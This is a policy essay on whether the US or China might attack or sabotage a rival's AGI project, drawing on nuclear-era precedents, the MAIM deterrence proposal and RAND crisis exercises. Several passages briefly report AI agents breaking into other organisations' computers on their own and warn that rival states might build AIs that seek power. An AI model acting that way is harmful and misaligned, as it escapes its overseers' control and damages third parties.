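An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to develop it will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind may think it has time to catch up. This matches the worked case, in which a shift over five years could pass without a war but the same shift in one year could not.

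The pressure to attack would also depend on what a rival expected AGI to do. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists the main capabilities that enthusiasts expect from AGI: irresistible offensive forces, defences that could stop a nuclear attack, explosive growth, and tools for manipulating another country's politics. A rival that expected the defences would have the most reason to hurry, because it could no longer deter an attack once they worked. Explosive growth would be less alarming, since turning it into military power might take years.

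An attack works best on a programme that depends on a few vulnerable sites. Burdette and Demelash suggest that if AGI requires enormous data centres, a country could protect itself by building several hardened ones far apart, so that losing one would not stop the work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that even today, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

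The harm to the attacker would depend mainly on whether the conflict stayed limited. Leaders might take the risk if they thought that the rival's success would leave their country defenseless and that an attack could prevent that success without starting a general war. They would need both beliefs, because a general war could destroy the country they were trying to save.

Taiwan matters for the last variable, because a leader on either side who thought war over the island was certain would have less to lose by fighting early than one who thought it was avoidable.

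### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This finding contrasts with the usual assumption that the country behind in an AI race is the likely attacker.

Suppose a state with AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war today, but that this will fall to 50% when its rival catches up. Attacking now would be worthwhile at any yearly cost below 0.8, twice the limit for a state with an even chance. A leader with a monopoly would also know what the technology could do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to rely on predictions. And if AGI helped the leader block retaliation, the leader's expected costs would fall while its chance of winning rose.

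On this reasoning, an American lead would make the United States a possible attacker as well as a possible target. The danger of an American attack would be greatest when a Chinese laboratory was about to catch up, which could be years after the American breakthrough. If China had the monopoly, American efforts to catch up might provoke a Chinese attack. But the leader would still risk nuclear retaliation by attacking, and it would have less to fear from waiting than a country facing defeat.

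Mueller's July 2025 paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, considers both kinds of attacker. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which includes the abstract, describes the paper as a classification of strategic responses that focuses on preventive actions. The responses range from accepting a rival's lead to attacking the rival. Mueller uses past shifts in power and the spread of nuclear weapons to identify what would push leaders towards an attack.

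In his chapter for the RAND collection, Mueller writes that an attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, or the people who build and pay for them. It could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, threats or propaganda. He thinks it matters especially how extreme an attack is and how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. A missile strike on a data centre would be extreme and easy to attribute. Corrupting a training run might be neither, but it would probably do less damage.

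Mueller writes that uncertainty about AGI could lead leaders to attack because they fear the worst, or to refuse to risk a war over a danger whose size and timing nobody knows. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss the danger as science fiction, because they have no concrete evidence or experience of it. But if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

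### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one, but not where all the important plants were or how soon the Soviets would succeed.

Leslie Groves of the Manhattan Project wrote in January 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic", they would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Some generals and scientists agreed, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman's government planned for a war with the Soviet Union but never decided to start one to protect the American atomic monopoly.

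An attack might well have failed. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers led by General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, and the United States had not used force to delay it. A year later, Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week.

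The US nuclear monopoly is the closest historical match to an AGI monopoly, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. But Truman's advantage was much smaller than the one people imagine AGI would give. A president with thousands of bombs, good maps of the Soviet plants and no fear for western Europe might have chosen differently.

### China's bomb, 1963–1964

By 1963, American spy planes and satellites had found several Chinese nuclear sites. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be extremely dangerous. In July he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also studied sabotage, commando raids from Taiwan and air strikes.

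In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. He expected the United States to remain so much stronger that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power very much. He also warned that an attack might miss hidden sites and would at best delay China's program. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

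China tested its bomb on 16 October, and American action had not delayed it. In August, American intelligence had thought a test before the end of the year unlikely. Analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium. If the United States had bombed only the reactor that analysts suspected of making plutonium, it would have missed the material for the first bomb.

Kennedy and the State Department planner had similar evidence about the Chinese programme. They disagreed about what a bomb would do for China. People who study AGI now have a similar disagreement about what it would do for the country that has it.

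### Soviet threats to China, 1969

In March 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had a small number of nuclear weapons, but it could not deliver many of them. The Soviet Union knew a lot about the programme because it had helped build it in the 1950s.

On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. Soviet officials dropped similar hints elsewhere. President Nixon had already told his advisers that it would not be in America's interest for the Soviet Union to crush China.

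Moscow did not attack. Historians disagree about whether it seriously intended to or only wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating. If it wanted negotiations, it got them when border talks began on 20 October. But Chinese leaders were frightened enough to leave Beijing that month and put their forces on alert. The threats did not slow China's nuclear programme, and it carried out two tests in September.

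This case is the closest of those here to the current situation between the United States and China, because the target already had nuclear weapons. It also shows how a threat meant to make a rival negotiate can lead the rival to prepare for war.

### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

France sold Iraq a research reactor called Osirak in the 1970s. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Experts disagreed about how suitable the reactor was for this, and it was subject to international inspections. Israel tried diplomacy, and many people also blame it for sabotaging reactor parts in France in 1979 and killing an Egyptian scientist who worked on the project. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it went into operation. Bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

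Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, but the attack may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, found that before 1981 Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without a firm decision to build one. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started a larger secret programme that used enriched uranium. Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of it. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

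Israel's attack on Syria worked better. In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a building in the Syrian desert. They showed a nearly finished reactor like one in North Korea. Israel asked the United States to bomb it. American analysts were confident it was a reactor but had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead. President Bush preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it. Israel considered this too slow and destroyed the reactor itself on 6 September.

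Syria cleared away the ruins and is not known to have built another reactor, so the delay seems to have been permanent. Syria had relied on North Korean help, all the important work was in one building, and a civil war broke out in 2011. Israel also kept quiet about the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate. A secret attack on an AI laboratory might give the victim the same chance to avoid a war, but only if the company attacked and its government could keep it secret.

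### The attacks on Iran since 2025

In June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons generally use. This was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel claimed that Iran was getting dangerously close to having one. Iran and the United States were still negotiating.

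Israel attacked on 13 June, bombing nuclear sites and killing senior officers and more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June, American bombers struck the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and two other sites. Trump said the attacks had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was.

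The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, less than nine months after the first attack. This war was much larger, its aims went beyond stopping the nuclear programme, and it killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Whatever delay the first attack achieved did not satisfy either government. By the earlier calculation, a one-year delay is worth only 10% as much as permanent prevention, so a government that relied on such delays would have to keep attacking.

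### What the nuclear record suggests

Each of these governments had to think about what the target could do in return:

| Target | Means of hitting back | Attacked? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | An army that could invade western Europe | No | None |
| China, 1963–64 | A large army near American allies | No | None |
| China, 1969 | A few nuclear weapons and a very large army | No | None |
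| Iraq, 1981 | Limited, because it was already fighting Iran | Yes | Disputed, and possibly none |
| Syria, 2007 | Missiles, which it did not use | Yes | Apparently permanent |
| Iran, June 2025 | Missiles and threats to Gulf shipping | Yes | A few months to two years, by American estimates |

The attackers chose targets that had no nuclear weapons and could not threaten the attackers' survival. This fits the worked case, in which high enough losses rule out an attack. But six cases are too few to establish why the attackers chose those targets. Johnson's advisers also thought a Chinese bomb would be tolerable, and the United States might have attacked a weaker China if they had believed otherwise.

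*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, is a statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000. It includes attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out, which provides more cases than the few famous raids alone. A government was more likely to attack or consider attacking another country's nuclear sites if the two countries had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests differed sharply.

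As a potential target for the United States, China meets all three conditions, because the two countries fought in Korea, China is an autocracy, and their interests clash over Taiwan and much else. The United States meets two as a potential target for China, since it is not an autocracy. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so their results cannot show how much the threat of retaliation would deter an attack on a country that did. They also had few actual attacks to study. In a companion study of attacks between 1942 and 2007, they found that bombing could delay a nuclear programme, but only under limited conditions that might become rarer.

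Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offer a different explanation of when states attack. As Political Violence at a Glance reports, they argue that shifts in power large and rapid enough to create a serious danger of war usually come from a state's own decision to arm. If rivals can see that decision clearly, they can threaten to attack, which gives the state a reason not to arm. War becomes more likely when rivals cannot see clearly, and they may then attack a programme that does not exist. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed that Iraq was rebuilding its banned weapons programmes, but it found no such programmes afterwards.

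Automated AI research is at least as hard to see as Iraq's weapons were. It also differs from a decision to arm, because a government that wanted to avoid provoking its rival would have to keep its own companies from doing something profitable and legal.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

A laboratory that keeps copies of its model elsewhere can restart it on other chips after losing a data centre, whereas a country that loses its enrichment plant has to build another one. Israel killed Iranian scientists because their knowledge was hard to replace, but killing researchers would do less to stop a laboratory where AI does most of the research, because it can run another copy of the model.

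The chips themselves are harder to replace. But a site with 100,000 of them holds only about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that companies have made. An American laboratory that lost such a site could probably rent computing power from other companies within weeks. A Chinese laboratory would have fewer spare chips, and export controls would make it harder to buy more. Bombing would therefore delay China longer than it would delay the United States, so Beijing has less reason than Washington to think that a single attack would work.

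AI sites are also much more tied to civilian life than Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain. The same data centre might run a laboratory's research agents and the computer systems of hospitals and banks. Private companies own most of the sites, and their staff are civilians. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal but that a preventive one usually is not. An attack that shut down hospital computers because of what a company might invent would be hard to justify, even to the attacker's allies.

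Nuclear programmes have visible stages that help a government decide when to act. Israel could aim to destroy Osirak before it held radioactive fuel, and inspectors could weigh Iran's enriched uranium. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that AI research has no such stages, so a government would have no obvious threshold for attacking. Governments would also have less time. Israel worried about Osirak for years before bombing it, but a laboratory that had automated its research might advance too far within months.

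An attack could also change what the target wanted. Saddam Hussein responded to the loss of one reactor by making the bomb a priority and hiding the work. If American missiles destroyed a Zhipu data centre, Beijing could take over the country's leading laboratories and move their chips to secret sites. Washington would then face a programme that was more hostile and much harder to monitor. If China attacked an American laboratory, Congress might fund a government AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

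Above all, the United States and China already have nuclear weapons, and each can expect to survive for at least a while if its rival succeeds. Their situation is more like that of the Soviet Union and China in 1969 than that of Israel and Iraq in 1981, though both countries now have far more nuclear weapons than China had then. Experts still disagree widely about the risk of preventive conflict. Patell and Guest place the proponents of MAIM at the high end of estimates and place Burdette and Demelash at the low end.

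Those estimates are easier to reconcile for bombing than for covert methods. If either country fired missiles at the other, the victim would know who had done it and might retaliate with nuclear weapons. A cyberattack that ruined a training run might go unnoticed and would be much less likely to start a nuclear war, but it might gain the attacker only a few weeks. A leader who would never consider bombing a data centre might accept that smaller risk to gain a few weeks.

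## Sabotage as a deterrent, and the case against it

Governments usually sabotage a project to stop it, but the threat of sabotage could also persuade a rival not to start. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

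### The proposal and its ladder

MAIM is a prediction that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, because they cannot trust the rival with it and because large AI projects are easy to damage. It is also a recommendation that Washington and Beijing make this standoff as orderly as they can.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the same case for general readers, says only that it "will become the default regime". The evidence fits the TIME version better, because AI projects are vulnerable now but no government is publicly known to have sabotaged one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why there are no visible threats or sabotage yet, beyond export controls. Perhaps neither government thinks the danger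 is close, or perhaps governments find the logic less compelling than strategists do.

The proposal includes an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile steps from mild to severe. The steps are espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and hostilities that spread beyond AI. Starting with a mild step gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that step is enough before trying a harsher one.

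*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists several measures meant to keep the standoff stable. Governments would explain which kinds of AI project they could not tolerate and how they might respond. They would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as a hostile act. In time, they would let each other verify where chips are and inspect data centres, with AI doing some of the inspecting.

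Leaving projects exposed is the strangest part of the plan. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a government that wanted MAIM to work might build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack killed fewer people. It might also stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and interfere without missiles. But weak security lets in criminals and terrorists too, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep dangerous AI away from them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends the opposite, which is to make the AI industry more resilient.

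### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to its own destruction. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made that standoff stable. They think AI sabotage clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Most of the argument concerns five conditions:

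| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | A missile launch | Some degree of automation in research |
| Ability to detect it | Sensors can spot incoming missiles | Much of the research is invisible from outside |
| Ability to carry out the threat | Surviving missiles would very probably get through | An attack may fail, or only cause a delay |
| A cost the target will not accept | The loss of its cities | The loss or delay of a project |
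| Limits on retaliation | Not needed, since retaliation is the threat | Needed, since the target may hit back |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack. MAIM threatens to disable a project before it becomes dangerous. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say it would only have to last some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement.

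The comparison with Iran probably helps the critics more, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and one round of bombing was still not enough.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it, because a government that does not expect sabotage will not hold back for fear of it. Chinese leaders have not publicly claimed that the first country to automate AI research would win permanently, so Washington could not assume that Beijing would expect sabotage.

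### Recursive self-improvement as the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursive self-improvement, which they call an "intelligence recursion", as the trigger. They define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, not research in which AI assists people. Their example is a rival state's huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI on its own.

There are good reasons to draw the line at automated research. It is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to become a very large one. It also involves the least human oversight, so even the leader's allies might fear an accident. A ban on it would not affect most commercial uses of AI.

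Laboratories approach fully autonomous research gradually, which makes it hard to decide when sabotage is justified. OpenAI's agents already complete some research tasks on their own, and if their share of the work keeps rising, there may be no single month in which the research becomes a threat to China. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem, because each step is too small to justify an attack. A laboratory could also have one person approve every experiment and then truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous, even if each approval took two seconds.

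A numerical threshold would not solve this. Suppose Beijing announced that it would act if any American laboratory reached twice its old speed. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could not establish whether the company had reached that threshold, so Chinese intelligence would be very unlikely to succeed.

Full automation may also be too late a place to draw the line. MIRI calls it the latest point at which a rival could react, with very little time between acceptable research and a decisive advantage. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the whole process could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier lines if it proved faster. The speed-up at Anthropic has been gradual, which is mildly reassuring, but people were still directing the research, so it is weak evidence of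 how fast progress would be without them.

The two countries could draw an earlier line, based on what a model can do, before anyone uses it to automate research. But training a model to be excellent at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, so it would be hard to ban one without the other. Models can also improve substantially after training, as developers refine them and add tools, so a model that tested below the line could cross it later. MIRI would rather draw the line at advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and it would be harder to justify attacking a data centre merely because it was large.

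Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a deterrent can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws also often rely on imprecise words such as "reasonable". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never be shot down.

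These examples show that some vagueness is tolerable, but they involve extreme cases that everyone can recognise, such as a national blackout. Governments have no comparable experience with AI research, and no court could tell Washington and Beijing what counts as reasonable. Vague threats are also less useful when the target has to stop something it is already doing. Other countries can heed a warning not to attack the American power grid by doing nothing, whereas an AI company would have to stop part of its daily work.

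### A line that companies would have to obey

Governments control their nuclear missiles, but private companies run most of the research that MAIM is supposed to deter. A threat from Beijing could stop Anthropic only if Washington took it seriously, knew how automated Anthropic's research was, and was able to make the company stop. MIRI warns that a government might leave its companies alone for fear that interfering would make the country lose the race.

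Competition within a country makes this harder. If Anthropic stopped at the line and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would lose customers and Beijing would still see an American breakthrough. Each government would have to hold all its leading laboratories to the same limit. Beijing could probably do this more easily because it has more control over its companies, but Washington would have more trouble checking China's compliance than Beijing would have checking America's.

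In September 2026, The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age* urged Trump and Xi to agree on "hard red lines", including containment rules for recursively self-improving models. The editorial gave no test for deciding which models qualify. For now, recursive self-improvement would be a better reason for governments to demand information than to attack. An unnecessary question does little harm, and a government could ask well before it was sure that a laboratory had crossed the line.

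### Detecting a violation

Governments can see little of what happens in each other's laboratories, and the proposers expect the threat of sabotage to press rivals into accepting inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs the threat to get inspections but cannot threaten to punish violations it can't see without inspections. It could instead threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres, but that would look like blackmail.

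*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful and argues that states could deliberately become more visible to each other and better able to commit sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to begin with ordinary espionage and develop into shared verification.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's reply to the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear that before then each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the danger would exist anyway, but a policy of sabotaging whatever looks threatening gives laboratories a strong reason to hide and makes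 a mistaken report more likely to end in an attack.

### Delaying a project or stopping it

The argument that sabotage would work depends on AI development being concentrated. A leading model needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that Hendrycks and Khoja consider too big and too hot to put underground easily. They describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. They also say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that a company that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

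Critics doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a rival's AI project. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that algorithms and hardware will keep improving even if particular data centres are attacked, so a state may eventually no longer need an enormous site to surpass today's models.

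Delays are less effective against a laboratory that has automated its research. At four times its old speed, it could turn a four-month lead over an unautomated rival into 40 months within a year. If sabotage stopped all work for three months of that year, the lead would still grow to 28 months. Saboteurs would have to keep the laboratory idle for nine months in every twelve to stop the lead from growing. At twice the old speed, six months would be enough, so sabotage would be most useful early, when the evidence to justify it was weakest.

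Sabotage might damage trust as well as equipment. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with an American model, or just claim to have done so, and leave the US military afraid to use it. That could delay the military effects of a breakthrough without delaying the research.

Better defences could make MAIM more dangerous. A laboratory with thousands of capable agents could set many of them to finding and fixing its own security flaws. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks then stopped working, the threat would depend entirely on missiles. Both sides would lose the milder options, which are supposed to give them time to think.

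### A cost the target would not accept

Even reliable sabotage might fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage.

Suppose a project costs 1, succeeding is worth 20, and giving up is worth nothing. If the project has a chance *s* of being stopped, trying is worth

20 × (1 − *s*) − 1

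which is positive unless *s* is above 95%. A threat that only endangers the project therefore has to be almost certain to work. If a state also expected a punishment worth 20 whenever its project was stopped, it would give up once *s* passed about 48%.

This is why MIRI thinks MAIM would drift from denial, which means making the forbidden project fail, towards punishment, which means hurting the target elsewhere, for example by attacking things unrelated to AI. Denial is usually more stable when it works, but if sabotage can only delay a project, a state would have to threaten more to deter its rival. Leaders who dislike gambling might still give up at a much lower risk than the calculation suggests, particularly if they thought the project could also escape their control.

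Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even if it did not prevent a bid for superintelligence. The racing state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. And if it ignored repeated warnings and refused all inspections, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using MAIM to slow a race and gather information, but it is a weaker claim than the name's implication that malfunction is assured.

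### Retaliation

Nuclear deterrence discourages a first strike because the victim could still strike back. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM does the opposite by making the first strike a standing policy.

The target of sabotage could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The United States could threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, and China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. China could make similar threats to protect Zhipu or DeepSeek, but these might be less credible because it has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

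Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require retaliation or attribution, since a state may hold back for fear of sabotage even if it would never learn who was responsible. They consider sabotage self-defence rather than aggression, because the bid for total dominance that it disrupts is coercive and can be considered an act of war. They expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and compare this to mutual assured destruction, an idea that would have seemed absurd in 1930.

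This explains why the attacker might feel justified, but an American president whose country had just lost a data centre would be unlikely to accept that the company's research had been the real attack. A defender of the proposal, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that a state could undermine MAIM by threatening all-out retaliation, and that MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence because states are uncertain about their rivals and about whether attacks would work.

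### How likely it is to work

Delaney reduces the argument to three claims and estimates the chance that each is true if the earlier ones are:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

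Multiplying these gives about 25%. He doubts the first claim partly because many influential people in China are sceptical that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. He doubts the second partly because Beijing fears escalation and hopes to catch up by other means. He also doubts the third, because Washington might think Beijing was bluffing. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

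The 25% is the chance that the first two claims hold and Washington also backs down. Delaney describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but by his own definition the first two claims are enough for that, and their combined probability is 42%. The estimates also leave out the best outcome for a deterrent, in which the United States never races and China never has to attack.

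Delaney's estimates assume an American lead. If China were ahead, the first claim might be more likely, because American leaders already talk about second place as a disaster. The third might be less likely. Delaney expects Washington to back down mainly because American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and Xi does not face voters.

Delaney thinks that whether anyone should want MAIM to succeed depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one would mind China having a share in the future. A long delay could give researchers time to make AI safer. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that rivals in a sabotage standoff would want AI systems that favour their own side and can police the other, which might encourage the systems to seek power. The paper reaches no conclusion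 on whether the overall effect on safety would be good or bad.

### One exchange of sabotage

Suppose an American lab is training a model that the Chinese government believes will take over most of the lab's research. A covert Chinese cyberattack ruins three weeks of work, and nothing obvious connects the attack to China.

The laboratory may at first mistake the damage for an ordinary fault, since training runs often go wrong. If it does, the exchange ends there, but the sabotage doesn't deter the United States, which doesn't know it was attacked. Being able to deny the sabotage protects China from retaliation but makes its warning unclear.

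If investigators found signs of an intrusion, China would be the obvious suspect, but not the only one. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot compete in any other way. The attack may not have come from a state at all, since AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers on their own. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that even Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a model. American intelligence might tell the president it was 60% confident that Beijing was responsible.

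The president could stop here. The company would repair the damage and improve its security, and an official could privately tell Beijing that Washington suspected it was responsible and would respond to another attack. Losing three weeks is far less harmful than a fight with a nuclear power, and Beijing could deny everything without losing face. But if Beijing was responsible, it might conclude that sabotage had no serious consequences and try again.

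Alternatively, the president could order a similar attack on a Chinese laboratory. If Beijing was guilty, it might accept this as a fair reply and stop. If it was innocent, it would see an unprovoked attack by the country already ahead, and might decide that Washington was trying to make its lead permanent.

From then on, each side has to decide whether to attack again. The payoffs below are invented, but they show how the choice depends on the risk of war:

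| | The other side stops | The other side attacks again |
|---|---|---|
| **You stop** | 0 | −2 |
| **You attack again** | 2 | −1, with some risk of war |

Suppose a war is worth −100, and each round in which both sides attack carries a 0.5% risk of war. If the other side attacks, attacking again is worth about −1.5 and stopping is worth −2. Attacking is also better than stopping if the other side stops, so both keep attacking, although both would prefer a truce. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the risk is 2%, attacking again when the other side attacks is worth about −3, so each side would rather stop than have both attack. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, which makes the game Chicken.

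In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth applies both games to the AI race. He recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down, but each can raise the risk of a fire and hope the other gives in.

A low risk of war in each round can be more dangerous than a high one. Leaders might reasonably accept a 0.5% risk once, but after fifty such rounds the chance that a war has started is about 22%. Leaders would also accept more risk if they thought falling behind in AI would end their country's independence. If they therefore valued falling behind at −50 instead of −2, they would attack again even if the risk of war in that round were almost 50%.

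Playing repeatedly can also make peace easier, because each side can reward restraint and punish attacks. Kluth credits this with helping to stabilise the Cold War. But each side has to know what the other has done. If both stopped their sabotage and a Chinese training run then failed because of a software bug, Beijing might think Washington had broken the truce.

The exchange would be easiest to stop while the damage was small and few people knew about it. The two governments could also stop after retaliation of similar scale, especially if both then limited their own projects. Delaney thinks Washington would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but that a China worried enough to attack might also agree to slow down. Both leaders could then present the slowdown as a safety measure instead of a surrender.

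Publicity would make the exchange harder to stop. The American company might have to explain the lost weeks to its investors, and Wildeford and Delaney expect that once the story was public, negotiating could look like giving in to blackmail. An attack that spread further than planned and shut down a hospital's computers would make restraint harder still, as would a fear that time was running out. If the laboratory recovered from the first attack within weeks and then repelled the second, Beijing might have to either accept the breakthrough or bomb the data centre with missiles it could not deny sending.

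If Washington attacked a Chinese laboratory first, the laboratory would probably take longer to recover than an American one, because it would have fewer spare chips, so a second attack might seem unnecessary. But Washington would find it harder to tell whether the first attack had worked, and Beijing might be quicker to treat damage to a company such as Zhipu as an attack on the state.

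## What crisis exercises and models have found

No US or Chinese leader is known to have faced a rival that had fully automated its AI research, so researchers have studied the decision by asking officials and analysts to act it out, building mathematical models of it and writing stories about it. Exercises are good at revealing what officials would argue about and what information they would want. Models can show which assumptions lead to a race or to sabotage, but neither method can determine how likely a real president or general secretary would be to order an attack.

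### A Chinese crash programme

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss it and recommend a course of action. The scenario then advances, usually to a worse situation, and they repeat the process. Each game takes two hours. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and said the aim was to prepare for crises rather than predict them.

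The Two Moonshots scenario is the closest to this report's subject. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it claims amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

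The players first had to judge whether China could keep to its timetable and whether the company was exaggerating. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

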